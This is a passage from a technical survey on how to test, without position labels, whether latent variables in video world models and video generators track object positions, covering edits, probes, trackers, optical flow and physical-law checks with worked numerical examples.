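Shrivastava and colleagues write that they tracked one point per video, and each column covers 30 videos, so a difference of a few points in the red dot's score means little. The larger gaps are more convincing. Frozen video models clearly contain a lot of information about where surfaces move, though less than a specialised tracker can extract.

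The generator starts from a noisy copy of the whole video, which contains evidence of the object's later positions. A good track therefore shows that the model can follow motion that is partly visible in its input, but not that it could have predicted that motion from the first frame.

Some failures are also ambiguous. In one case the dot stayed fixed to the frame while the scene moved. A red dot could reasonably be dirt on the lens, so this isn't strong evidence that the model had lost track of the object. In other cases the dot jumped between the left and right sides of a symmetrical body, or slipped from the edge of an object onto the background.

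### What a mark reveals about a latent

Marking tests a whole model, from input frame to output frame, rather than any particular latent. A successful test supports part of the claim about use, because the predicted frame depends on how the marked surface moves. To learn about a latent, the researcher must compare its path with the mark's. If the mark on a ball moves 25 pixels and the latent rises by 25, their scales agree.

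Comparing displacements again misses a constant offset. A mark at the ball's centre would reveal the offset, but someone would have to find the centre first, which amounts to one position label. Rotation can also make a latent that tracks the centre perfectly look wrong. When a ball with a radius of 10 pixels makes half a turn, a mark on its rim moves 20 pixels relative to the centre.

The test needs a model that predicts something at each location in the frame. LeWorldModel predicts one vector for the whole frame, so it has no per-location predictions to check for the mark.

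### Following a point by matching features

Another method needs no mark and uses only the model's internal features. In a video diffusion transformer, each patch of each frame has two vectors, a query and a key. The similarity between one patch's query and another patch's key determines how much the first patch draws on the second. *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers* (Nam, Son and colleagues, 2025) takes the query at a chosen point in the first frame and finds the most similar key in each later frame. The locations of those keys form the point's path.

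With the generator CogVideoX-5B, the method scored 46.9% on DAVIS and 49.2% on Kinetics. On DAVIS, 84.3% of the points were within 16 pixels of the correct position, but only 5.2% were within 1 pixel.

These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table above. Nam and colleagues report 42.1% for DINOv2 on DAVIS, while Shrivastava and colleagues report 31.2%. Model version and test procedure can evidently affect scores as much as the differences between methods do.

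Only a few layers matched points well. Some others produced wrong matches with high confidence, because they matched each point to the same location in every frame, regardless of what had moved there. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the position codes that the transformer adds to its patches. On a slow video, this mistake could look like success, because with a 16-pixel threshold, a match that never moves counts as correct for any point that has moved less than 16 pixels. A researcher should therefore compare the result with a baseline that assumes no movement, and choose clips in which the object travels a long way.

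Further training can also weaken the ability. A version of CogVideoX-2B fine-tuned to animate still images scored 16.4% on DAVIS, compared with 46.3% for the original model.

Matching objects between frames may rely only on appearance. A red ball is easy to find again if nothing else is red. *Image Diffusion Models Exhibit Emergent Temporal Propagation in Videos* (2025) found that image generators that were never trained on video can follow objects from frame to frame. *Video Diffusion Models Excel at Tracking Similar-Looking Objects Without Supervision* (2025) removes the appearance cue by using identical-looking balls, and found that motion features from a video diffusion model were enough to tell them apart. It also found that these models capture motion even when the input is so noisy that mostly coarse signals, such as changes of position, remain.

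Matching supports the claim that the features contain position information. Because the coordinates come from where the best match lies on the grid, the test doesn't show that any number inside the features equals a position. It also can't reveal an offset in a separate latent unless the starting point, which the researcher chooses, is known to be the object's centre.

### Teleporting an object

A model that has learned how objects move should predict poorly when an object jumps across the frame. Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel for this in Two-Room, Push-T and the cube environment. They measured how much the predicted future differed from the observed one in three versions of each trajectory: the original, a version in which an object changed colour midway, and a version in which objects jumped to random positions.

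Teleportation raised the error significantly in all three environments (p < 0.01 in a paired t-test). The colour change had a weaker effect that wasn't significant. The other two models, PLDM and DINO-WM, were less selective. Both responded to colour changes as well as teleportation in Two-Room and Push-T, but DINO-WM didn't respond significantly to either in the cube environment.

The rise in error shows that LeWorldModel's latents respond to a change in position. It says less about the predictor, because the predictor hasn't seen the jump when it makes its prediction. Write p for the predicted latents, z for the latents of the normal next frame and z′ for those of the edited one. The jump changes the error by

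‖p − z′‖² − ‖p − z‖²

Since p is the same in both terms, the difference comes only from how the encoder represents the edited frame. A predictor that repeated the last latents would also have a large error after a jump.

Even on raw pixels, prediction error would rise more for teleportation than for many colour changes. Suppose a ball of n pixels has a brightness of 1 on a black background, and the prediction is a copy of the last frame. If the ball jumps to a new place, n pixels are wrong where it was and n where it is now, so the squared error is 2n. If it stays still and its brightness drops to 0.5, the squared error is n/4, an eighth as large. Maes and colleagues don't report a pixel baseline, so the contrast between teleportation and colour isn't by itself evidence of physical understanding.

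The Push-T test also moved the agent and the block together, so the result doesn't show which of them the latents track. Moving one object at a time would show this.

The teleportation test is therefore evidence for only the weakest claim, that position information is present. It misses a constant offset shared by the predicted and observed latents, because the offset cancels from p − z′. It also misses a wrong scale. If a ball jumps 40 pixels, an accurate predictor's squared error rises by about 1,600 for a latent in pixels and by about 400 for one at half scale, and both increases look like clear spikes.

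### When prediction error says something about physics

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested what else can raise or lower the prediction error. They propose six checks. Two measure whether a linear classifier can tell possible events from impossible ones using the latents, and how the latents shift when appearance or physics changes. The other four concern the error. It should rise when the model receives the wrong action, it should not depend mainly on appearance or static content, it should be higher for impossible events under each condition, and a threshold chosen on some scenes should work on others.

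The check with wrong actions avoids the main problem with the teleportation test. The observed frame stays the same and only the prediction changes, so any rise in error must come from the predictor. LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and the related model JEPA-WM all passed.

But colour also mattered, even in LeWorldModel. Hristov and colleagues changed an object's hue without moving it, and matched the size of the pixel change to the one caused by a wrong action. At the two larger sizes, the hue change raised LeWorldModel's error more than the wrong action did, with each measured against its baseline. This doesn't contradict Maes and colleagues, because an effect that isn't significant in one experiment may still exist.

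The error also depended on the new colour. In 233 of 256 Push-T episodes, recolouring the block in the agent's blue gave a higher error than recolouring it in an unfamiliar orange, although the block's position was the same. The prediction was also the same, so almost all of the difference came from how the encoder represented the recoloured frame.

Even removing all motion didn't reliably lower V-JEPA 2's error. In an average video of physical interactions, the real clip had no more error than still versions made by repeating one of its frames in about 84% of the windows tested. Changing the hue throughout a clip lowered the average error.

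The most direct test used a falling ball. Some videos had a solid platform below the ball, and others had a gap. In both cases, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping over the gap and falling through the platform are physically impossible.

| What is below the ball | Possible event | Impossible event | Event with the higher average error |
|---|---|---|---|
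| Platform | Stops | Falls through | The possible one |
| Gap | Falls | Stops in mid-air | The impossible one |

V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. Testing only the gap would have suggested that the error detects impossible events. A threshold fitted on separate scenes classified 80.7% of events correctly at the gap but 27.1% on the platform, where guessing would give 50%. It flagged about 69% of the possible events as impossible.

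A teleportation test on unlabelled video is more informative if it moves one object by several different distances. If the latent is a linear function of position, the average rise in error should grow with the square of the distance, provided the usual prediction errors aren't biased in any direction. A latent that encodes only which half of the frame the object is in would change only when the object crossed the middle. Recolouring the object by a matched amount and running the same edits on a model that copies the last frame would show how much of the rise is due to the change in the picture alone.

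## Tests that change the latent and watch the output

Moving an object in the video shows whether a latent follows it. To find out whether the model uses that latent, a researcher has to keep the video fixed and change the latent. If the latent equals a ball's horizontal position in pixels and the rest of the model relies on it, adding 8 to it should move the ball 8 pixels to the right in the output and change nothing else.

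For a model with a decoder, the test has four steps:

1. Encode a frame and decode it without any change.
2. Add a known amount δ to one latent and decode again.
3. Cut each object out of the first picture and find the shift that best matches it to the second.
4. Repeat this for many frames and several values of δ, both positive and negative.

Comparing the picture decoded from the edited latent with the one decoded from the unedited latent, rather than with the original frame, keeps ordinary reconstruction errors out of the result. No step needs position labels.

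### Slope, leakage and appearance

Suppose the scene contains a box and a ball with a brightness of 200, and editing one latent gives these results:

| Added to the latent | Ball moves right (pixels) | Ball moves down (pixels) | Box moves right (pixels) | Ball's brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8 | 0 | −1 | 190 |
| −5 | −4 | 0 | −0.5 | 195 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 205 |
| 10 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 210 |

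The slope is 0.8 pixels of ball movement per unit of the latent, and the leakage to the box is 12.5% of the ball's movement. The ball's brightness also changes by 5% for every 8 pixels it moves. This latent mainly controls the ball's horizontal position, but its units aren't pixels.

If only one latent encodes the ball's position, the slope from editing that latent is the reciprocal of the slope from shifting the ball in the video. For example, if shifting the ball 8 pixels raises the latent by 4, then adding 4 to the latent moves the drawn ball 8 pixels. The slopes are 0.5 for shifting and 2 for editing, and their product is 1. More generally, if an autoencoder redraws the ball in the right place, multiplying the two slopes for each latent and adding up the products gives 1 for small movements.

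A product below 1 therefore means that other latents also help place the ball. Suppose latents 3 and 7 both equal the ball's position and the decoder averages them. Both latents have a slope of 1 against the ball's position, but adding 8 to latent 3 alone moves the drawn ball only 4 pixels. If the decoder instead uses only latent 7, editing latent 3 doesn't move the drawn ball at all.

Comparing the two pictures can sometimes reveal a constant offset, which the distance moved can't. When an edit moves the ball by more than its width, the pictures differ in two separate patches, one where the ball was and one where it is now. If the latent was 40 before the edit and the centre of the old patch is at 43, the latent is 3 pixels too low. The comparison requires an unchanged background, no shadow, and a decoder that draws the ball where it was in the original frame, and it treats the middle of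 the visible outline as the object's position.

### A car in another lane

Longa and Henriques edited latents in both of their real videos. For the traffic clip, they chose new coordinates for the car and decoded them to make two new videos. In one, the car drives at a steady speed in a different lane, and in the other it changes lanes and accelerates. For the pool video, they sent the balls along straight paths through new positions, and also made them collide and slow down.

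The researchers chose these movements themselves because their network has no predictor, so the pool collision isn't evidence that the network had learned anything about collisions. They show the edits as pictures and don't measure slope or leakage.

The training clip never showed the car in another lane, so the ability to move it sideways must come mostly from the decoder's design, which makes whatever it draws for a pair of coordinates move with them. The decoder could still have failed, because it also receives a fixed code for each location and had never drawn a car at the locations in the other lane.

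In the pool video, large receptive fields made the decoder draw the balls further from their coordinates. They also made it include so much background with each ball that the pictures were poor near the edges of the table.

### What-if videos

Editing the latent before the prediction step is a stronger test, because the model then has to predict the effects of the edit. Daniel and Tamar did this with DDLP, their latent particle model, on simulated scenes in which a ball rolls into a group of objects. They selected one object's particle by hand, changed its position, size or appearance, and let the model predict the rest of the video. In their example, they add 0.2 to a coordinate that runs from −1 to 1, a shift of 12.8 pixels in a 128-pixel frame. They write that the predictor generalised well to these edits, and support this with example videos rather than measured positions.

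They made the same change in each of the first four frames, so the object's apparent speed didn't change. Suppose a ball is at 20, 24, 28 and 32 in those frames. After adding 12.8 to all four positions, the next position should be 48.8. If the predictor ignored the edited coordinate and took the position from other latents, the ball would return to 36.

The edited particle also has to stay on the same object throughout those frames. When Daniel and Tamar removed the tracking that ensures this, the total error in predicted ball positions over ten steps rose from 0.149 to 2.736 on videos of bouncing balls.

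With a simulator, a researcher could start the ball 12.8 pixels to the right and compare the true outcome with the model's prediction. With an unlabelled video, the researcher can instead move the ball in the input frames by cutting and pasting. If the coordinate is the only latent that encodes the ball's position, editing the frames and editing the coordinate should produce the same predicted video.

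### Models without a decoder

LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2 predict latents, so they produce no images in which to measure movement. A researcher can train a decoder on the frozen latents, but it may add information that the latents lack.

For example, suppose the latents contain a box's position but not a ball's, and the ball is always 10 pixels to the right of the box in the training video. The decoder can still learn to draw both correctly. Adding 8 to the latent for the box then moves both objects, as if the latents contained the ball's position too. Testing on frames in which the ball is somewhere else would reveal the problem, because the decoder would still draw the ball beside the box. If the video has no such frames, the researcher can make some by cutting out the ball and pasting it elsewhere.

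A decoder trained afterwards may also use different latents from the predictor. If latents 3 and 7 both equal the ball's position, the decoder might rely on latent 3 and the predictor on latent 7. Editing latent 3 just before decoding would then move the ball in the output, even though the predictor doesn't use that latent. Testing whether the predictor uses a latent requires editing it before the predictor runs.

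One way to run the test without a decoder is to search the video for the frame whose latents are closest to the edited ones, then measure how far the object in that frame is from its original position. A real frame can't contain an invented object, but the measurement is only as precise as the available frames allow.

Another test copies one latent between frames and compares the predictions. Suppose the predictor runs on a frame and on a copy in which the ball is 8 pixels further right, and the two predictions are 10 units apart. The predictor then runs again on the first frame's latents, with only latent 3 replaced by its value from the second frame. If the new prediction is only 2 units from the prediction for the moved ball, latent 3 accounts for most of the difference between the first two predictions.

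### Editing along a direction

In an unstructured vector, no single latent has to equal a position, so the researcher has to change many latents at once. The amounts added to the latents form a direction.

Shifting the ball in the video and measuring how much each latent changes per pixel gives a vector of slopes, v, without using labels. Adding t·v to the latents should move the ball t pixels in the output, as long as the latents change linearly with position.

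A probe's weights also form a direction, but fitting the probe requires labels, and moving along its direction may change more than position. Suppose latent 1 is x + c and latent 2 is c, where x is the ball's position and c its brightness. The probe for x subtracts latent 2 from latent 1, so its weights are (1, −1). Adding 4 times these weights raises latent 1 by 4 and lowers latent 2 by 4, which moves the ball 8 pixels but also lowers its brightness by 4. The direction found by shifting the ball is (1, 0), which changes only the position.

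Joseph and colleagues edited the direction of a ball's motion in V-JEPA 2, using the probes they had fitted one after another to count the dimensions that encode this direction. Each probe covers two dimensions because it estimates both the sine and cosine of the angle. To steer a clip towards a target angle, they adjusted the latents within the probes' dimensions until the probes estimated that angle, and left the other dimensions unchanged.

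The test clips showed balls rolling in eight directions, and the target was always 90 degrees. A separate probe, fitted only on the test clips, read the angle after the edit.

| Probes used for the edit | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| None | 82.9° |
| 1 to 5 | More than 50° |
| 20 | 11.9° |

Controlling the direction of motion thus took about 40 dimensions. The main text also reports an error below 0.5 degrees when the edit uses every probe. That error was probably measured with the same probes used to make the edit, which agree with the target by design, so 11.9 degrees is the more useful result.

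Redundancy could explain why a single probe had so little effect. If 20 copies of a quantity contribute equally to a reading, changing one moves the reading only a twentieth as far as changing all 20 would.

This experiment shows that many dimensions encode the direction of motion and that a researcher can overwrite them. It doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 uses those dimensions to predict, because the separate probe read the edited latents directly, without the predictor. It also doesn't show how many dimensions a researcher would need to edit to change the encoded position.

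### Changing a learned game

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) measured how edits changed the predictions of world models, including IRIS. IRIS learns to imitate Atari games by converting each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicting the next tokens with a transformer. Zhang took the true positions in Breakout from the game's memory and fitted linear probes to predict them. The best R² was 0.85 for the ball's horizontal position, 0.58 for its vertical position and above 0.99 for the paddle.

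Zhang then scaled a probe's direction to length 1, multiplied it by α, and added the result to the activations in one of the transformer's middle layers. Zhang used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the next-token probabilities changed. The correlation between the size of α and the divergence was about 0.97 for the ball's two coordinates and the paddle, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

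However, almost any direction could produce a correlation like this. For small edits, the divergence grows with α² along any direction that affects the output. If α takes the values 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, the correlation between α and α² is 0.96. A random direction would be the natural comparison, but Zhang doesn't report one for these edits.

The divergence also doesn't show where the ball went. A random disturbance and an edit that moved the ball 8 pixels could produce the same divergence. Decoding the predicted tokens into a picture and measuring the ball's displacement would distinguish them.

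At α = 40, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball, which Zhang takes as a sign that the model relies more on the paddle. But the same α may correspond to a large movement of the paddle and a small one of the ball, because the edit raises a probe's reading by α‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the probe's original weights. Setting α = t/‖w‖ would make each edit raise the reading by t pixels.

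### Suppressing a direction

A researcher can also remove information about an object from the latent and see whether predictions get worse. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, ran this test with unusually thorough controls. They trained three types of network to predict eight frames of two simulated objects from the preceding eight. Free motion, collisions and objects that pass out of sight each made up a third of the 900 sequences.

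They then fitted a linear readout to the networks' hidden states, with one set of weights each for ordinary motion, contact and hidden objects. The direction for contact is its weights minus the average of the other two sets, scaled to a length of 1. Writing u for this direction and z for the standardised hidden state, the edit is

z → z − α(z·u)u

With α = 1, the component along u becomes its average over the training data. Liu and Chen measured how much this raised the squared error of the predicted positions, either around a contact or while an object was hidden. They compared the increase with those from suppressing a random direction of matched size, suppressing a random set of dimensions, and using shuffled labels. The control figures below are calculated from the differences they report.

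| What the edit suppressed | Rise in error around contact | Rise in error while an object was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The matching direction | 0.00317 | 0.00711 |
| A random direction | 0.00135 | 0.00845 |
| A random set of dimensions | 0.00177 | 0.00482 |
| A choice based on shuffled labels | 0.00123 | 0.00122 |

Around a contact, suppressing the contact direction raised the error more than any control did. For hidden objects, suppressing a random direction raised the error more than suppressing the direction expected to matter. In both cases, suppressing the matching direction raised the error in all nine networks, so the two results would have looked equally convincing without the controls. Liu and Chen therefore describe the evidence for hidden objects as mixed.

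Before any edit, the networks' average squared error was only about 0.0001 to 0.00025. Even the random edits were therefore large disturbances.

These results don't show whether a network can find positions in video, because the networks received the objects' positions and velocities as inputs. The readout also distinguishes types of event rather than coordinates, and fitting it required event labels.

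The controls are still useful for video models. If one direction carries all the information about a ball's position, suppressing it should make the model predict as though the ball were at its average position. If the positions have a standard deviation of 20 pixels, the mean squared error should rise by about 20² = 400. At α = 0.5, each predicted position is off by half as much, so the rise should be about 100. Random directions should have much less effect. A rise far above 400 would suggest that the edit had damaged something else.

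Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between patches close together in space and time, in the layers where direction becomes readable. The R² for the direction of motion fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while accuracy on a control task, classifying still images, hardly changed (33.7% to 33.1%). General damage to the network is therefore an unlikely explanation for the drop. The experiment shows how the network computes direction, but not what it uses direction for.

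### Edits that create unfamiliar latents

An edit can change the output just because it produces latents unlike any the model has encountered. The simplest cause is an edit that is too large. If a latent normally varies between −2 and 2, adding 8 takes it far outside that range, and a change in the output then reveals little about what the latent normally does. Starting with small edits and plotting the object's movement against δ shows where the response stops being regular.

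Unusual combinations of latent values are harder to notice. If latents 3 and 7 always indicate the same ball position in real frames, changing only one creates a conflict that the decoder wasn't trained on. It might draw the ball halfway between the two positions, or two faint balls. Adding t·v avoids this by changing both latents together.

The 2026 particle model of Daniel and colleagues can hide such a problem. Each of its particles normally stays near one patch of the frame. If a researcher moves a particle to the opposite side of the frame, the decoder still pastes that particle's small picture at the new coordinates, so the frame may look correct. But the predictor has never received that particle so far from its patch, so the next prediction may be unreliable.

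A researcher can check an edit by encoding the edited picture again. Suppose they changed a latent from 52 to 60. If the encoder returns 60 and the other latents are unchanged, a real frame could have produced the edited latents. If it returns 55, the decoder only partly applied the edit.

A test can also change the latent in several ways, to check whether the result depends on using unusual values. Zhang replaced IRIS's tokens one at a time with zeros, an average token or a random token from the model's own vocabulary. Zeros may be unlike the model's usual inputs, but the random tokens are ones it normally uses. In Breakout, all three replacements gave nearly the same ranking of tokens by importance (rank correlations above 0.92), so unusual values probably don't explain the ranking.

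A specific, predictable change in the output is much better evidence that the model uses a latent than an arbitrary change is. Suppose adding 8 to a latent moves the predicted ball 8 pixels, the ball continues from there at its old speed, and the other objects stay on course. A random disturbance is very unlikely to do all of this, so the result would be strong evidence that the model uses the latent to predict the ball's position.

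When an edit has no effect, the conclusion is less certain, because the model may not use the latent or other copies of the same information may have compensated. In Joseph and colleagues' experiment, editing with a single probe had little effect on a quantity that the latents clearly contained. It's therefore worth simultaneously changing all the latents that respond to the object before concluding that the model doesn't use them.

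## Agreement with measured motion, laws of motion and repeated training

The tests so far involve editing either the video or the latent. A researcher can also check the latent without editing either, by comparing it with the motion visible in the pixels, the objects' laws of motion, or the latents from other training runs.

### Measuring motion in the pixels

With a fixed camera and a plain background, subtracting one frame from the next is enough to measure motion. If a bright square 9 pixels wide moves 3 pixels to the right, the difference is zero except in two strips, a bright one at the front of the square and a dark one behind it. Each strip is 3 pixels wide, which equals the displacement. The centres of the strips are 9 pixels apart, which is the width of the square, not the displacement. Camera shake or a change in lighting would add differences across the frame.

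Optical flow estimates a displacement for every pixel. Classical methods assume that a surface keeps its brightness as it moves, which *EvReflection* (2026) writes as

∂I/∂t + ∇I·v = 0

Here I is the brightness, ∇I is its slope across the image and v is the motion. If brightness rises by 10 per pixel towards the right, and one pixel darkens by 20 between frames, the pattern has moved 2 pixels to the right.

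The equation also shows where flow fails. Inside a ball of uniform colour the slope is zero, so any v satisfies the equation. *Domain-Adapted Deep Optical Flow for Multiphase Velocimetry in Unsteady Cloud Cavitation* (2026) describes this problem in clouds of vapour lit from behind, which look like featureless silhouettes. A straight edge provides only the motion across it, while a textured patch provides both components, as an exercise in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates. If a reflection slides over the scene, each pixel it covers combines two motions, and no single v fits both. If a lamp dims, brightness changes although nothing moves. *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models* (Reijalt, 2026) includes frame pairs of this last kind in a test set organised by cause of failure.

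Current networks use much more context than a single pixel. *FAST* (2026) reports an average error of 0.94 pixels on the easier version of Sintel, a benchmark made from an animated film. *Dense Flow from Adaptive Correspondence* (2026) gives a better idea of the errors to expect on unfamiliar video. Its network, trained only on synthetic images, had average errors of 2.10 pixels on the harder version of Sintel and 3.11 pixels on KITTI, a set of real driving scenes.

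Hidden surfaces cause much of the remaining error. In an earlier network that the same paper analyses, 6.4% to 13.9% of pixels were occluded or out of the frame, but they contributed 41.9% to 52.7% of the error. If 10% of the pixels contribute half the error, their average error is nine times that of the other pixels.

A low average error can also hide a complete failure on a small object. If a ball covers 1% of the frame and moves 20 pixels, a flow field that gives it zero motion adds only 0.2 pixels to the average error.

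### Trackers and segmenters as substitute labels

A point tracker follows a chosen point through a whole video. Most trackers were trained with labels, often on computer-rendered scenes, so using one only removes the need to label the video under test. *StreamTAP3D* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared current trackers using TAP-Vid's accuracy score, which averages over thresholds from 1 to 16 pixels.

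| Tracker | DAVIS | Kinetics | RoboTAP (robots) | DriveTrack (driving) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTracker3 | 77.4% | 71.9% | 80.8% | 65.9% |
| AllTracker | 76.3% | 72.3% | 82.8% | 63.1% |
| Track-On2 | 79.4% | 71.9% | 82.1% | 71.0% |
| StreamTAP3D | 78.2% | 72.2% | 84.0% | 70.6% |

A tracker that was always 1.5 pixels off would score 80%. Real trackers are usually closer than that and occasionally far off. The scores may also overstate their accuracy, because most points in the TAP-Vid benchmarks are static and few need to be found again after disappearing, as *Probing and Leveraging Video Diffusion Transformer Features for Robust Point Tracking* (2025) points out.

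General-purpose AI models have recently overtaken these specialised trackers. In *Tracking Any Point with Agentic Visual Reasoning*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a tracker's suggestions and tools for magnifying and comparing parts of a video. On 2,000 test points from real videos, it scored 73.9%, against 67.9% for the best tracker. The score also requires the model to recognise that the point is visible. The tools helped most with precision. Working from two frames without them, GPT-6 Astra placed 87.1% of visible points within 16 pixels but only 23.8% within 1 pixel. The tools raised the 1-pixel figure by 16.4 percentage points.

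The difference was much larger for points that had left the view and returned. The agent scored 76.9% on these and the best tracker 40.1%, while agreement between two human annotators was 79.3%. But the agent reads at least 141,000 input tokens per point when it handles each point separately, so it is better suited to reconnecting a track after a gap than to measuring every frame.

Trackers fail in fairly predictable situations. *RoboTrack* (2026) shows that they lose points when an object moves quickly, turns or disappears behind a hand, and that they confuse small objects with the background. *Track-On2* (2025) reports jitter and drift on plain or repetitive surfaces. *Densemarks* (2025) manually checked 100 videos of faces and found that, even in this steady footage, the tracker wrongly marked about 9% of tracks as invisible and about 3% of tracks drifted noticeably. Chen and colleagues'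 agent sometimes chose the wrong one of two similar parts, such as the two fingers of a gripper.

A video segmenter outlines the whole object instead. *SAM3Dual* (2026) reports that the winning entry in an August 2026 challenge on difficult videos scored 69.82 out of 100 on a combined measure of overlap and outline accuracy. *Evidence-Driven Failure Diagnosis and Recovery for Video Object Segmentation* (2026) describes failures of the segmenter SAM 3, such as following the wrong one of two LEGO figures after a cut and outlining a spectator when another target left the view.

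The centre of a segmenter's outline gives an estimate of an object's position, not only its displacement, so it can reveal a constant offset in a latent. However, an inaccurate outline can shift this estimate. *When Tracking Fails* (2025) found that SAM 2 often outlined just the tip of a surgical tool. If an outline covers only the right half of an object 20 pixels wide, its centre is 5 pixels too far right, and a correct latent appears to be 5 pixels too far left.

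### Fitting the latent's movement to the object's

A researcher can use a tracker or flow network to measure how far an object moves between frames, then fit the latent's changes to those displacements. The example below uses the half-scale latent from earlier, with a ball that moves back and forth.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position x (unknown) | 20 | 24 | 32 | 26 | 28 |
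| Measured displacement d | | 4 | 8 | −6 | 2 |
| Latent z = x/2 + 10 | 20 | 22 | 26 | 23 | 24 |
| Change in latent Δz | | 2 | 4 | −3 | 1 |

The slope of the best line through the origin is

Σ d·Δz / Σ d² = (8 + 32 + 18 + 2) / (16 + 64 + 36 + 4) = 0.5

So the latent z changes by half a unit per pixel. Dividing z by 0.5 gives the right scale, but the result, 2z = x + 20, is 20 pixels too high in every frame. As in the shift test, the offset cancels in every Δz, so more data can't recover it.

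If the fit includes a constant, that constant should be zero, because it is how much the latent changes when the object stays still, not the offset.

Measurement noise makes the slope too small. Random errors with variance σ² multiply it by D/(D + σ²), where D is the average squared displacement. With a typical displacement of 2 pixels and a typical error of 1 pixel, a latent that gives the position exactly in pixels gets a slope of 0.8 instead of 1. Comparing frames far enough apart for the ball to move 20 pixels raises the slope to 400/401, as long as the tracker hasn't drifted.

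Fitting both coordinates at once gives a two-by-two matrix of slopes, which also shows rotation and mirroring. However, the movements come from the video itself, and other things may have changed with them. If a ball gets brighter as it rolls towards a lamp on the right, a latent for brightness also has a positive slope. Cutting out the ball and pasting it elsewhere avoids this problem.

### When the tracker and the model err alike

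Agreement between a latent and a tracker is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each has a typical displacement error of 3 pixels, after the latent's displacements are converted to pixels. If the errors are independent, the typical disagreement is √(9 + 9) ≈ 4.2 pixels. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, it is √(9 + 9 − 2 × 0.9 × 9) ≈ 1.3 pixels. The two agree much more closely in the second case, although neither is more accurate than in the first.

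A tracker and a video model are likely to share errors because the same frames are hard for both. In *Benchmarking SAM2-based Trackers on FMOX* (2025), every tracker tested lost a falling object in the same frame, probably because of motion blur. When two identical balls cross, a tracker and a video model could both swap them.

Some trackers are built from video models. The tracker in *Probing and Leveraging Video Diffusion Transformer Features for Robust Point Tracking* uses features from a video generator, so it would be a poor independent check on that generator.

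*Real-World Point Tracking with Verifier-Guided Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) trains a network to choose the most reliable of six trackers in each frame. This can correct a mistake by one tracker, but not a mistake that all six make, such as following the wrong ball.

A researcher can estimate the accuracy of each of three sources without labels if their errors are independent. Suppose the mean squared disagreement is 13 between the latent and the tracker, 10 between the latent and a flow network, and 5 between the tracker and the flow network. The latent's mean squared error is then (13 + 10 − 5)/2 = 9, a typical error of 3 pixels. If the latent and the tracker share errors, they disagree less and this estimate is too low. Frame differences are a useful third source in simple videos because they involve no learned features.

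### Constant velocity and free fall

Laws of motion provide a check that needs no tracker. A ball that rolls without friction, parallel to the image, moves the same distance in every frame between collisions. A latent that follows it should therefore satisfy

z_{t+2} − 2z_{t+1} + z_t = 0

Positions of 10, 20, 30 and 40 pass this test. A latent equal to x²/10 would be 10, 40, 90 and 160 in those frames, and the left-hand side would be 20 each time. So the test can detect a nonlinear warp, but not a wrong offset or scale.

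Free fall can determine a latent's vertical scale. Gravity adds 9.8 metres per second to a falling object's speed every second, which at 30 frames per second is 9.8/30² ≈ 0.0109 metres per frame per frame. If a football 22 centimetres wide covers 44 pixels, each pixel spans half a centimetre, so the falling ball's vertical position should have a second difference of about 2.18 pixels. If the latent's second difference is 1.09, its scale is half that of the position in pixels.

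But second differences are very sensitive to noise. If each latent value has an independent error of 1 pixel, the second difference has a typical error of √(1 + 4 + 1) ≈ 2.4 pixels, which is more than gravity contributes. Fitting a parabola to nine frames reduces the error in the acceleration to about 0.11 pixels per frame squared.

These laws also apply to motion in space, not in the image. A car that drives away from the camera at a constant speed appears to slow down, so a latent that correctly tracks its image position would fail the constant-velocity test. Air resistance, friction and a moving camera cause similar failures.

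Passing is weak evidence by itself because many useless latents also pass. A constant latent and one that counts frames both have a second difference of zero, and one that records slowly fading daylight comes close. Gupta and colleagues' velocity penalty had the same weakness, since motionless centroids satisfied it.

Collisions make the test more demanding. A viewer can note the frames in which a ball hits a wall without marking the ball's position. The latent's velocity should be steady before each collision and change abruptly when it happens. If the wall is vertical and the ball loses no speed, the horizontal velocity should reverse while the vertical velocity stays the same. A latent that tracked only the frame number or fading daylight would not show these changes.

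### Straight latent paths

For a whole vector of latents, researchers often measure straightness instead. Write Δ_t for the change in the vector from frame t to the next. The score is the average cosine of the angle between successive changes:

S = average of (Δ_t · Δ_{t+1}) / (‖Δ_t‖ ‖Δ_{t+1}‖)

A straight path scores 1 and a path that reverses at every step scores −1. Independent noise in many dimensions scores about −0.5, because a random jump in one direction tends to be followed by a jump back.

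Maes and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's latent paths on Push-T became straighter during training, although no term in its loss rewards straightness. They were also straighter than those of PLDM, whose loss includes a term for smoothness. This shows that the latents change in an orderly way, but not that they change with an object's position.

A latent that doesn't track position can score higher than one that does. If a ball moves in a circle and turns 45 degrees per frame, its exact coordinates score only cos 45° ≈ 0.71. A single latent can only rise or fall, so the cosine between successive changes is 1 or −1. If it reverses in 2 of 20 pairs of changes, it scores (18 − 2)/20 = 0.8, whatever it encodes.

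Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, found a similar pattern in the environment where a robot arm moves a cube. They trained one JEPA to infer the action from successive latents, and a second to do that and also match the true physical state. LeWorldModel's planning scores come from its own paper.

| Model | Straightness | Directions containing 95% of the movement | Planning success |
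|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.69 | 17 | 74% |
| Trained to infer actions | 0.62 | 30.2 | 85% |
| Trained on the true state as well | 0.55 | 32.8 | 87% |

The model trained on the true state had the least straight paths. LeWorldModel's movement was concentrated in fewer directions, and its cosines were mostly near 1 with a few near −1, much like the single latent above. Liu, Huang and colleagues suggest that training on the physical state makes real turns more visible in the latents.

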